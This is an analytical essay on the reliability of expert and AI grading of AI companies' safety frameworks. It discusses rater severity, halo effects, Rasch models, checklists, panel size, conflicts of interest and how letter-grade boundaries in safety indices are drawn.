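Other graders bunch their scores in the middle of the scale. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) analysed the 1-to-7 scores that 15 trained people gave to news summaries, most of them written by AI. Three people were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe graders also stood out for keeping to the middle, which makes the best and worst work look more alike than it is. In AI safety, an expert who is unsure about a framework may well choose a C because it can't be very wrong.

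The halo effect, in which a grader's overall impression affects the scores for separate criteria, is harder to detect. An expert who admires a company might give it good grades for both transparency and feasibility without really judging either.

Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, found signs of this at a global bank. After watching demonstrations, a panel scored ten AI platforms on nine criteria, including memory, planning and ease of use. Cronbach's alpha (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha), which measures how closely the scores on different criteria rise and fall together, was 0.98 out of 1. Ali and colleagues concluded that the panel had measured "roughly one-and-a-half constructs rather than nine".

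I expect some of that pattern to be real, because a capable company may do many things well. Averaging the panel's scores also removes individual quirks that would have weakened the pattern. The bank didn't keep each person's scores, so nobody can tell how much each explanation contributes.

Ali and colleagues recommend requiring separate evidence for each criterion and scoring the criteria in separate sessions or with separate groups of specialists. Sunkavalli (2026) tested a similar approach in *LLM Judges as Raters*, using AI models that grade school essays. Requesting each score separately roughly halved the halo effect. After allowing for the essays' quality, the typical correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Nobody has shown that this works as well for human experts, who remember which company they graded in an earlier session.

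### Separating a severe grader from weak work

A severe grader who scores every company lowers all the scores by about the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. But if different people grade different companies, a company can come last because its graders were more severe. The same problem affects comparisons over time when the panel changes.

Testing organisations correct for severity with a many-facet Rasch model, which builds on the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It treats each grade as the outcome of four things:

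log(probability of a tier / probability of the tier below) = quality − criterion difficulty − grader severity − tier threshold

Quality is a property of the framework. Difficulty is higher for criteria on which all frameworks tend to get low grades, and the threshold reflects how hard it is to reach one tier rather than the tier below. All four are measured on the same scale, the natural logarithm of the odds.

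Suppose a framework has a quality of 1.0, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the threshold between C and B is 0.5. For a lenient grader with a severity of −0.5, the result is 1.0 − 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, and the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of a B over a C. For a severe grader at +1.0, the result for the same framework is −0.5, and the odds are about 1.6 to 1 in favour of a C.

Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so a computer estimates them from all the grades. If Ann gives lower grades than Ben to the same frameworks, she is more severe. If Ben also shares some frameworks with Carla, the computer can compare Ann with Carla, even if those two never graded the same document. Without such links, there is no way to tell whether one group of graders was harsher or had worse frameworks to grade. A version that gives each grader their own thresholds can also detect bunching, because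 the thresholds for leaving the middle tiers are unusually hard to cross when a grader avoids the extremes.

For the doctors' exam, McManus and colleagues calculated that correcting for examiners' severity would leave the result unchanged for 95.9% of candidates. Another 2.6% would pass instead of failing, and 1.5% would fail instead of passing. *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* explains that the effect was small partly because ten different examiners marked each candidate. McManus and colleagues suggest that pairing strict examiners ("hawks") with lenient ones ("doves") may be better than adjusting marks afterwards.

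AI safety scorecards are much less suited to the method. The exam produced 142,030 marks. Seven experts grading nine companies in six domains, as in the July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, would produce at most 378, and fewer in practice because the experts skip domains outside their field. With so few grades, estimates of each expert's severity would be rough.

The usual model also assumes that a grader's severity is fixed. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the model doesn't account for graders who are harsher on some subjects than on others, or whose severity changes during the grading. Severity can depend on the quality of the work. On two of four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli found that AI graders were relatively generous to weak essays and relatively harsh on strong ones.

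A more basic problem is that severity may be a considered opinion. McManus and colleagues mention a suggestion that doves care most about the candidates and hawks about protecting patients from incompetent doctors. Likewise, an expert who gives every AI company an F for credibility may believe that no existing method keeps the risks acceptable. The 2024 rubric allows that judgement, but a Rasch model would treat it as severity and subtract it. This correction makes sense for ranking companies, but it could remove an expert's most important judgement about the industry as a whole. The model also measures severity relative to other graders or a chosen reference, so it can't show that the entire panel is too lenient.

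### What anchors achieve

Anchors, the written descriptions of each score, should help most with vague criteria. *A review of rubric use in higher education* found that rubrics can lead graders to "a relatively common interpretation" of students' work, though it called for more rigorous research on reliability and validity. But the psychiatrists who graded chatbot replies agreed very little, even though they had an anchor for every score.

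*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) found much better agreement between AI graders when they had a written rubric. The graders rated how serious it would be to leave a particular fact out of a medical note that AI had drafted from a consultation. Two models working without a written severity rubric agreed with a kappa of only 0.177, while two models with one reached 0.662.

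The rubric probably helped, but these figures don't show by how much. The models that graded without it were successive generations of one family, and they graded 171 matched items. The models that graded with it came from different families, and Fox and colleagues calculated their agreement on 683 items. We would expect related models to agree more, which makes the improvement look more impressive, but the change of items could have raised or lowered agreement.

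Fox and colleagues also compared one model family's grades with and without the rubric, and kappa was just 0.39. Both of the models that used the rubric graded more severely with it than without it. The rubric therefore did more than reduce noise, because it changed what the models counted as serious. Whether that change was an improvement is a medical question. A little evidence suggests that doctors can apply the rubric too, since an independent clinician's grades matched exactly on 9 of 12 findings and were one step away on the other three.

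### What training achieves

The best evidence on training comes from a small experiment with an older version of the tool for grading clinical trials. In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability of the Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool*, da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned four inexperienced doctoral students to two kinds of training. Two students got a one-hour lecture and optional reading. The other two got the lecture, detailed instructions, and feedback on ten practice articles, which took about eight hours in total. All four then graded 56 trials of physical therapy for knee pain.

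Agreement between the two students with minimal training ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.38, depending on the question, while the intensively trained pair reached 0.93 to 1. With only two people in each group, some of the difference may reflect the individuals rather than the training.

Agreement with experienced graders improved much less. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.81 after minimal training and from 0.41 to 0.90 after intensive training, with a statistically significant improvement on only two of the questions. One of the experienced graders had also trained the students, so part of this agreement was with their own teacher. The trained students agreed perfectly with each other on whether the people measuring the outcomes knew which treatment each patient had received, but their shared answers often differed from those of the experienced graders (kappa of 0.41).

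Training also helped when evidence was missing. In 75% of the trials, the experienced graders couldn't tell whether the people enrolling patients could foresee which treatment each patient would get. The intensively trained students had rules for such cases, and their agreement with the experienced graders on this question was 0.30 higher than the other pair's. The rules helped the students handle the gaps consistently but didn't supply the missing information.

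Results with the newer tool, RoB 2, are more modest. D'Souza and colleagues cite a test in which four people using it reached an agreement of only 0.16. In a follow-up, a guide written for the specific set of trials improved agreement, but to no more than 0.42.

I doubt that eight hours of training would make AI safety experts agree as closely as da Costa and colleagues' students did. The students were new to the task and had no settled views. Explaining what "adequate" means won't change the mind of an expert who thinks AI could escape human control within a few years.

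Discussion among experts can clear up misunderstandings, but Alaga and colleagues warn that participants in a Delphi study may follow the leading experts rather than the best arguments. Organisers could instead state a disputed assumption in the rubric, for example by asking everyone to grade robustness as if AI abilities might improve sharply within a year. Experts who disagree about that forecast could then still agree on the grade.

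### What checklists achieve

A checklist replaces one broad judgement with many narrow ones. This seems especially useful for AI graders, because Fox and colleagues found that they are bad at noticing what is missing. The researchers made flawed copies of accurate medical notes, then checked whether AI graders scored each copy lower than the original. Counting a tie as half, eight versions of the grader did so for 79 to 94% of the copies with added or altered content, but for only 50 to 63% of the copies with a fact removed. Guessing would achieve 50%. Human reviewers don't seem to share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they missed most of both.

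The weakness matters for safety frameworks because many of their worst flaws are omissions. An AI grader asked whether a framework is robust might examine the safety margins it finds and not notice that there is no stress test.

Fox and colleagues got better results when the AI first listed the facts that should be in the note and then checked them one at a time. One version of this method detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both still missed most of the notes with omissions. The graders ran on tight computing budgets, and a second model family did somewhat better without a checklist, so the exact figures may not apply to other AI graders.

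A checklist also has to include the right items. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked AI graders to pick the better of two answers using yes/no checklists. The graders were 27 percentage points less accurate with checklists written by AI models than with checklists written by people. The AI models mostly failed to include requirements that the task implied but didn't state. People writing a checklist for a safety framework could easily make the same mistake, since even experts disagree about what the requirements are.

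### The price of precision

The experts in the opening example would agree more if the rubric replaced "adequate safety margins" with a yes/no question about whether the framework states a margin as a number. Both would answer no. If the company then added a margin of 1%, both would answer yes, and the framework would get full marks for a margin that might be useless. The grades would be more consistent but would measure robustness less well.

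SaferAI openly accepted this tradeoff. Its checklists make scores easier to verify, but they give credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can score well for defining danger thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or for promising an outside audit even if it then chooses an auditor who lacks the expertise.

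Graders can also agree closely when a scale works badly. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models answer questions about hateful comments on social media. On whether a comment called for violence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, which is acceptable by the usual standard. But a Rasch analysis showed that the models weren't using the five possible answers as a properly ordered scale.

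Alaga and colleagues regard the subjectivity of their criteria as partly an advantage. For example, if nobody knows how large a safety margin should be, a number in the rubric would make graders agree on an arbitrary figure, and companies would write their frameworks to match it. An abstract criterion lets an expert reject a framework even if it satisfies every item on a checklist. Alaga and colleagues still encourage others to develop indicators that are easier to assess.

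Their defence is convincing for credibility and robustness, where the science is unsettled, but much weaker for other parts of their rubric. Whether a framework makes clear who is responsible for carrying it out, or whether outsiders have audited it, is close to a question of fact, which a checklist could mostly settle with little loss of validity. For robustness, a checklist could record whether the company states a margin and how large it is, and the experts could then explain whether they think it is enough. They might still give a B and a D, but readers would know that they disagreed about whether the margin was large enough, not about what the company had promised.

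## How much expertise does grading take, and how many graders are enough?

Alaga and colleagues give credibility and robustness as examples of criteria that require expertise in AI safety and governance. The other five criteria also require knowledge, but much of it is easier to find.

To grade credibility, an expert must judge whether the company has identified the right threats, set sensible danger thresholds, and chosen tests and safeguards that work. Suppose a framework lets the company release any model that fails a test of whether it can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Few people are qualified to judge that rule, because doing so requires both enough biology to know which steps of growing the virus are hard and enough machine learning to tell whether a model failed because it lacks the ability or because the testers prompted it badly.

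Robustness concerns how tests and safeguards fail, a problem older industries have studied for decades. Alaga and colleagues borrow the idea of overlapping safeguards from fields like nuclear power and aviation. They also suggest pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that the framework has failed and work out why. A nuclear safety engineer could judge whether a company has done this properly, but would need an AI specialist's help to judge whether two tests for dangerous abilities are likely to fail for the same reason.

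Grading feasibility takes both technical and practical knowledge. A machine learning researcher can say whether the science behind a commitment exists yet. Judging whether the company has the staff, money and time takes someone who has run similar projects, preferably with access to the budget. An experienced auditor may well be a better grader of compliance and empowerment than an AI researcher, because judging them means finding out how the company divides responsibility and whether safety staff can resist pressure from a product team.

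Any attentive reader can grade part of the transparency criterion by spotting jargon and ambiguous promises. But Alaga and colleagues also want the description to be complete enough for outsiders to implement the framework, and noticing what is missing takes someone who knows what a framework needs. Similarly, for external scrutiny, graders can check the record to see whether an outside review took place, but they need judgement to decide whether the reviewers were competent and independent.

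Organisers could therefore have the scarce experts grade only credibility, robustness and the technical part of feasibility, and have auditors, lawyers and trained readers grade the other criteria. The Future of Life Institute already divides its panel in this way, so fewer people grade each domain.

### A small field with many ties

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on governance and other non-technical work. The field has probably grown since, but far fewer people could serve as graders, because some work for the companies that scorecards grade and many of the others specialise in subjects that have little to do with company policy.

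In a field this small, conflicts of interest are hard to avoid. SaferAI graded G42's framework after helping to write it. G42 finished ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and its 38% for governance was second only to Anthropic's 49%. Nothing suggests that Stelling and colleagues favoured G42, but they derived their criteria from earlier work by Siméon Campos of SaferAI and others. A company that takes advice from the people behind a rubric will probably write a document that fits the rubric, even if the graders are honest. An outside team could have scored G42, though its scores might have been harder to compare with those of the other 11 companies.

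The Future of Life Institute says it chose its seven experts for their expertise and absence of conflicts of interest. One of them, Robert Trager, also works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where the 2024 rubric comes from. Another leads an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, and a third initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. These aren't financial ties to the companies, and people who know a subject well usually have opinions about it. Still, company leaders who think catastrophic risks are exaggerated might reasonably ask whether anyone on the panel takes that view seriously.

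In its latest survey, the institute asks companies whether their outside testers have financial, governance or commercial ties to them. Scorecard publishers could disclose the same information about their graders.

### Do experts agree more than other graders?

There is far more evidence on this question from research funding than from AI safety, because funders ask specialists to score proposals and keep the results. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. They had 43 reviewers score and critique applications from a set of 25, with more than one reviewer for each application.

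According to the university's summary, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), the NIH reviewers' scores for the same proposal differed as much as if they had read different proposals. Each reviewer tended to give worse scores when they listed more weaknesses, but reviewers differed in how they converted a given number of weaknesses into a score. Two graders of a safety framework could likewise list nearly the same flaws, and one could give it a B and the other a D.

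The NIH had funded all 25 applications, some immediately and others after revision, so the experiment shows that experts couldn't separate good proposals from excellent ones, but not whether they would recognise a bad one. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* suggests that they would. With a cut-off score for funding, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81 to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise in the subject agreed no more often than pairs with less, and their scores were slightly further apart.

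Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. In 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders, specialists whom the funders had picked for their knowledge of a topic disagreed with each other more than members of general panels did, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The difference was 0.088 points on a seven-point scale, or about 15% of the average disagreement.

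That 15% is the gap between specialists and panel members who also reviewed applications in depth. In-depth reviewing was itself associated with 6% less disagreement, so the gap between specialists and ordinary panel members is about 10%. Specialists may notice more to disagree about, or funders may send them the hardest applications. Hesselberg and colleagues conclude that reviewers' time and effort reduce disagreement more reliably than expertise.

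Reviewers' scores can be close together without being reliable. One Norwegian funder had the least disagreement of the four funders, measured in points, but also the lowest single-reviewer reliability, at 0.18, because its reviewers gave nearly everything a similar score. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who judged applications for European Union research fellowships and training. But those proposals were generally strong, so the close scores don't prove that the experts could tell them apart.

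Expertise might still make grades more accurate. A panel of non-experts can agree perfectly because everyone has missed the same flaw, and an expert who spots it will lower the panel's agreement. To test accuracy, researchers need to compare grades with later outcomes. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-up patents. A reanalysis found that nearly all of this predictive power came from the top 2% of scores. Between 2% and 20%, where funders usually set the cutoff, the scores predicted almost nothing.

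Nobody can run such a test for credibility yet, because the frameworks are meant to prevent catastrophes that haven't happened, but compliance can be tested. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework commits it to sharing such results. Scorecard organisers could find out whether the experts know something that other graders don't by checking each year whether the companies with the best compliance grades broke the fewest promises.

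### How many graders make a reliable average?

The average of several grades is more reliable than one grade. Charles Spearman and William Brown, who worked separately, published a formula in 1910 that shows by how much:

reliability of the average = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single grader and k is the number of graders. For the psychiatrists who graded chatbot replies, r was 0.269. Three such graders give a combined reliability of (3 × 0.269) / (1 + 2 × 0.269), or 0.52. Seven give 0.72, ten give 0.79, and reaching 0.80 takes eleven.

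The answer depends heavily on the starting point:

| Reliability of one grader | 3 graders | 7 graders | 20 graders | Graders needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.087 (the doctors' least reliable qualities) | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 42 |
| 0.269 (the psychiatrists' scores overall) | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 11 |
| 0.60 (a hypothetical field of very unequal companies) | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 3 |

Three graders may be enough to separate the best companies from the worst, but comparing similar companies could take a dozen or more. The *AI Safety Index* has seven experts, and if only four of them grade a domain, a single-grader reliability of 0.269 would rise to just 0.60. The four Norwegian research funders also had low single-reviewer reliabilities, from 0.18 to 0.29, and used an average of three to five reviewers per application. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that the funders would need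 8 to 14 reviewers to reach 0.75.

Adding graders seems to help more than correcting for their strictness, at least in Norway. Removing every reviewer's general leniency or strictness would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement was specific to an application or to one reviewer's reaction to it. This fits poorly with Pier and colleagues' finding that people convert weaknesses into scores differently, since correcting for strictness should remove at least part of that difference.

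The formula assumes that the graders' errors are independent. If one expert is having a bad day and another has misread a paragraph, their mistakes tend to cancel out, but a mistake that every grader makes does not.

Suppose a framework deserves a D, but all the experts rely on the same misleading test results from the company and would give it a C on average, with a standard deviation of one grade. The average of seven experts will typically be within about 0.4 grades of a C, and the average of 20 within about 0.2. The larger panel's average varies less, but it is still centered one grade too high.

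A larger panel also does not resolve differences of value. If half of all experts would give a framework a B and half would give it a D, because they worry about different dangers, a large panel's average will be close to a C, a grade that none of them would give.

A small panel's result depends on who happens to be on it. If four experts give a B and three give a D, the average is 2.14 on the Future of Life Institute's scale. Replacing one of the experts who gave a B with someone who would give a D lowers the average to 1.86. That change in one domain would lower a company's overall score by about 0.05, roughly five times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in the July 2026 index.

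### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

A survey needs the fewest resources of the three procedures Alaga and colleagues propose, but it is still a lot of work for participants. SaferAI's team read more than 100 pages of frameworks to score 12 companies. If 20 experts graded the same companies on all seven criteria, each would have to do that reading, and together they would assign 1,680 grades. Alaga and colleagues would like more than 20 participants but expect organisers will often struggle to find them.

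The main advantage of a survey is that people grade alone, so they can't defer to a famous colleague's grade and their errors are more likely to be independent. The organisers can also publish the spread of the grades and the reasons behind them. But the participants see only what the company has made public, so when they grade compliance and empowerment they may all be guessing from the same few sentences.

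A Delphi study adds a workshop and a second round of grading. This takes more time and is hard to schedule, so fewer experts may agree to take part. In return, participants can correct someone who has overlooked a passage or misunderstood a test. However, they may also shift their grades towards those of the most prominent person in the room.

The NIH experiments show that agreement after a discussion can be misleading. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reported a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.08 for individual reviewers. After panel discussion, alpha within each panel rose to 0.67, almost exactly the minimum at which researchers draw tentative conclusions, but alpha between panels was −0.05. The members of each panel had come to agree with one another, but not with other panels that discussed the same applications.

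Hesselberg and colleagues likewise warn that discussion can bring scores closer together through authority and groupthink without improving them. The effect may be weaker in Delphi studies than in NIH panels, because Delphi studies begin with anonymous written reasons. Organisers could reduce it further by keeping the whole discussion anonymous and in writing. They could also divide 20 experts into two groups of ten that never meet. If both groups arrive at similar grades, readers have good reason to trust them. If the grades differ, agreement within each group is only weak evidence that its grades are right.

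Audits provide by far the best evidence, since auditors can read financial documents and watch the company carry out its safety tests. Alaga and colleagues expect this to help in grading credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment. But audits are the slowest method and probably the most expensive, and they work only if the company cooperates. Auditors will probably have to sign confidentiality agreements, which makes their grades hard for anyone else to check.

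An audit team is usually small, so a senior member's opinion can easily dominate, and there are few other grades to average it with. Better evidence should make each grader more reliable on questions of fact, such as whether the safety team has the staff it was promised, but it won't do much to settle a dispute about how large a safety margin should be. It would be sensible for auditors to establish the facts and publish them as far as confidentiality allows, and for a larger group of experts to grade the company independently from them.

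An auditor inside a company can find out whether staff follow the framework when a release is urgent, which outsiders can't learn from reading the framework. Audits help less with comparisons between companies. If only two of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* let auditors in, the experts would still have only public documents for the other seven. An audit could also lower a company's grade by uncovering problems that competitors can keep hidden.

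Auditors also need to be qualified and independent, which is hard in a small field. Alaga and colleagues credit METR, a research non-profit, with a crucial role in popularising safety frameworks. That would make it well qualified to audit them, but it would be judging how well companies carry out an idea it promoted. Auditors who need a company's permission to do their work may hesitate to criticise it harshly. People who have seen confidential material may no longer be free to serve on a public panel, which would further reduce the number of available graders.

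### What AI graders can take over

An AI model can read all the frameworks in minutes and doesn't get tired. It might therefore help with the shortage of experts, but how useful it is depends on who writes the checklist.

Zhang and colleagues had AI graders choose the better of two answers, using checklists written either by AI models or by people. The difference was largest on safety questions, where graders chose correctly 25 to 39% of the time with the AI-written checklists and 89 to 95% with the human-written ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but Zhang and colleagues had selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer looked more impressive. Newer models may do better. The right answer also often depended on when a chatbot should refuse a request, which is quite different from judging a company's policy.

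Even with a good checklist, some AI graders noticed that an answer failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway because it was better explained. Such a grader might notice that a framework makes nobody responsible for carrying it out and still give it a good grade for compliance because the rest reads well.

AI graders' overall rankings can be much more stable than their individual grades. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) used AI graders with checklists to score three AI models' answers to 615 questions from business school cases. Three different graders ranked the models in the same order overall, but their rankings on individual questions were identical only 35% of the time. The errors had a chance to cancel out over hundreds of questions, which they would not have over the seven criteria of the 2024 rubric.

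Patel and colleagues also compared the AI scores with those of three people with experience grading in business schools. On ten answers that all three graded, the correlation between human and AI scores was a moderate 0.54. In 74% of these comparisons, the human graders preferred the AI's score or thought it as good as their own. This is encouraging, but ten answers are too few to settle much, and a business case comes with a model solution to grade against, which nobody has for keeping advanced AI safe.

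For now, AI graders are best suited to the groundwork. They can find and quote relevant passages, list what has changed between two versions of a framework, and answer yes/no questions on an expert-written checklist. A person should check for missing commitments, since AI graders have been poor at noticing omissions. Dividing the work this way would give experts more time to grade credibility and robustness, which require deciding how much risk is acceptable and how much evidence is enough.

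Organisers shouldn't count repeated AI grades as extra experts. Averaging eleven runs of the same model reduces the random variation in its grades, but not the errors that every run shares. Models from different companies may share some of these errors too, because they are trained on similar text. The most capable models also come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose frameworks they would be grading, so at a minimum, no company's model should grade that company's framework.

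## How many quality tiers can graders tell apart?

Once graders have formed an opinion of a framework, they still have to turn it into a letter. The definitions of B, C and D in Alaga and colleagues' rubric are hard to keep apart ("commensurate" means in proportion to the stakes):

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the framework satisfies the criterion | "mostly" | "the core aspects" | "partially" |
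| Areas for improvement | "only minor" | "notable" | "major" |
| Effort compared with the stakes | "appears commensurate" | "just short of commensurate" | "not commensurate" |

"Mostly" and "partially" describe how much of a criterion a framework satisfies, while "core aspects" refers to which parts it satisfies. Alaga and colleagues don't specify which aspects are core. Suppose a framework includes backup tests, a stress test and yearly reviews, but no safety margins. It has three of the four indicators for robustness, so one grader could decide that it mostly satisfies the criterion and give it a B. Another could consider safety margins the core of robustness and give it a D.

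The descriptions of effort have a similar problem. An effort that "appears" commensurate gets a B and one that is "clearly" commensurate gets an A, so the difference depends partly on how sure the grader is. To give a C, for an effort that falls "just short", a grader has to know how much would be enough, which nobody knows yet. Taken literally, the description of a D also covers C efforts, because an effort that falls just short is not commensurate.

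A framework can also match different tiers in different rows. A small company may work very hard on a framework that still has major gaps, which suggests a B for effort and a D for the result. Alaga and colleagues give no rule for such cases.

The highest and lowest grades are easier to assign. An F means that almost every part needs work, and an A means that any further improvement would be marginal. Graders can also err in only one direction on a framework that deserves an A or an F, but in either direction on one that deserves a C. Alaga and colleagues expect the middle tiers to be the hardest to tell apart because frameworks there may differ less in quality.

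Many real frameworks may get lower grades. Alaga and colleagues made up 35 grades for their five hypothetical frameworks, and 22 of those grades are Ds or Es. For effort, those two tiers again differ only by the word "clearly", since a D is "not commensurate" and an E is "clearly not commensurate".

### Too fine or too coarse

A scale's tiers can be so fine that graders choose between neighbouring ones partly by chance. Merging tiers reduces this problem but makes it more likely that quite different companies get the same letter.

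*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) measured how consistently two people can use a four-level scale. Two assessors independently scored 15 security controls, which are protective measures such as a limit on how many requests a user can send, in each of two open-source AI projects. Each control had a written description for every level from 0 to 3. For request limits, 0 meant no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts to circumstances. Both assessors had to base their scores on the same types of file.

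The two assessors gave the same score to 18 of the 30 controls (60%) and were within one level of each other on 29 (96.7%). Huang and colleagues see this as a sign that the assessors weren't interpreting the scale in systematically different ways. But the scale has only four levels, so the assessors would have been within one level of each other about 68% of the time even if they had assigned the same mix of scores at random.

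The assessors disagreed most about level 1. At least one assessor chose it for 12 controls, but both chose it for only two, while at least one chose level 0 for 16 controls and both chose it for nine. Huang and colleagues found that disagreement was most common when a project's documents described a practice but the files didn't prove that anyone enforced it. Safety frameworks mostly describe what a company intends to do, so graders will probably face this difficulty more often. Two assessors and 30 controls are too few for a precise estimate, but judging a request limit should be much easier than judging credibility.

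Questionnaire researchers have studied how many answer options work best. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000), 149 people rated a shop or restaurant they had recently visited, using scales with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. The scales with two, three or four points did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability, validity and the ability to tell things apart, and results improved up to about seven points. In *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales*, Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008) likewise found little benefit beyond seven options, and they recommend four to seven. They warn that offering more options than people can distinguish may introduce new errors.

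By this standard, the 2024 rubric's six tiers and SaferAI's seven are reasonable. The 13 letter grades in the *AI Safety Index*, from A+ to F, look like too many. The three scores in the 2023 review of company policies look like too few, although the total over 42 practices could still take any value from 0 to 84. A rubric with only one letter grade per criterion has no such total to make up for coarse tiers. Safety graders may also be able to tell apart fewer tiers than the research on questionnaires suggests, because Preston and Colman's customers knew whether they had liked the service, whereas an expert may have little idea whether a safety margin is adequate.

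Engineers know the problem of coarse tiers from risk matrices, which are grids that sort hazards by likelihood and severity. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. For example, suppose one cell covers every hazard with a 20 to 40% chance of causing $20 to 40 million of damage. That cell includes both a 21% chance of losing $21 million and a 39% chance of losing $39 million, although the expected loss from the second ($15.2 million) is more than three times that from the first ($4.4 million).

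Coarse tiers can also hide improvement. Huang and colleagues' method rates how feasible each of 54 attack techniques would be against a project, from 0 to 3. They calculated how the ratings for one project, KServe, would change if eight controls all had the top score. Seven techniques dropped from level 1 to level 0, but the share of techniques at level 2 or 3 stayed at 52%, so that share alone would not show the improvement.

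### The margin of error in a grade

The standard error of measurement shows how far a grade is likely to be from the one that an endless supply of similar graders would give on average:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of the companies' grades. Suppose it is one tier and the reliability is 0.72, the estimate for the average of seven graders who are each as consistent as the psychiatrists were. The standard error is then √(1 − 0.72), or 0.53 tiers, so a 95% interval extends about one tier (1.96 standard errors) in each direction. A company with an average of C could therefore deserve anything from a B to a D.

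Comparing two companies is harder, because both grades contain errors. The standard error of the difference is 0.53 × √2, or 0.75 tiers, so two companies need to be about one and a half tiers apart before the panel can be reasonably sure which is better.

The psychometricians Benjamin Wright and Geoff Masters proposed a way to count how many levels of quality a set of scores can separate, if the centres of neighbouring levels have to be at least three standard errors apart:

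levels = (4G + 1) / 3, where G = √(reliability / (1 − reliability))

For graders like the psychiatrists, and an SD of one tier, the results are:

| Graders | Reliability of their average | 95% interval | Levels they can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | ± 1.7 tiers | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.52 | ± 1.4 tiers | 1.7 |
| 7 | 0.72 | ± 1.0 tiers | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.88 | ± 0.7 tiers | 3.9 |

A panel of seven graders could separate two or three levels of quality, far fewer than the six tiers of the 2024 rubric. Separating six would take a panel reliability of about 0.95, which would require nearly 50 graders. If the companies differ widely in quality, with the single-grader reliability of 0.60 suggested earlier, seven graders could separate between four and five levels.

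These figures probably understate the uncertainty in some places. The formula gives every company the same margin of error, even though graders may find middling frameworks harder to place. It also leaves out errors the whole panel shares.

### How OpenAI lost its plus

A small change in a score can change the letter grade if the score is close to a boundary. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, while Google DeepMind's 2.01 was 0.01 above the cutoff for a C.

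In the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, published in December 2025, OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+. Its score then fell by 0.03 points, which dropped it a tier, and the July table marks the change with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but it kept its C.

A drop of 0.03 could have many causes. Two of the eight experts left the panel between the editions and one joined, and the institute added indicators for military use and major safety incidents. One expert's grade might have made up the 0.02. If all seven experts had graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, its overall score would have risen by 1/42, or 0.024, to about 2.30. In a domain with fewer graders, the same change would have raised the score more.

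OpenAI's domain grades changed much more than its overall score. They fell from B to C+ in risk assessment, from C+ to C in governance, and from B to B- in information sharing, but rose from C- to C in current harms and from D to D+ in existential safety. These changes almost cancelled out, so the lower overall letter describes them poorly. The institute's report also gives two letters for the same score of 2.28, a C in its tables and a C+ in the text on overall rankings.

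The letters also depend on a choice about rounding. The published grades in both editions fit a rule of rounding down, under which a company gets a C+ only if it reaches the full 2.3. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter instead, six of the nine companies would have a higher grade in July 2026:

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
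| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

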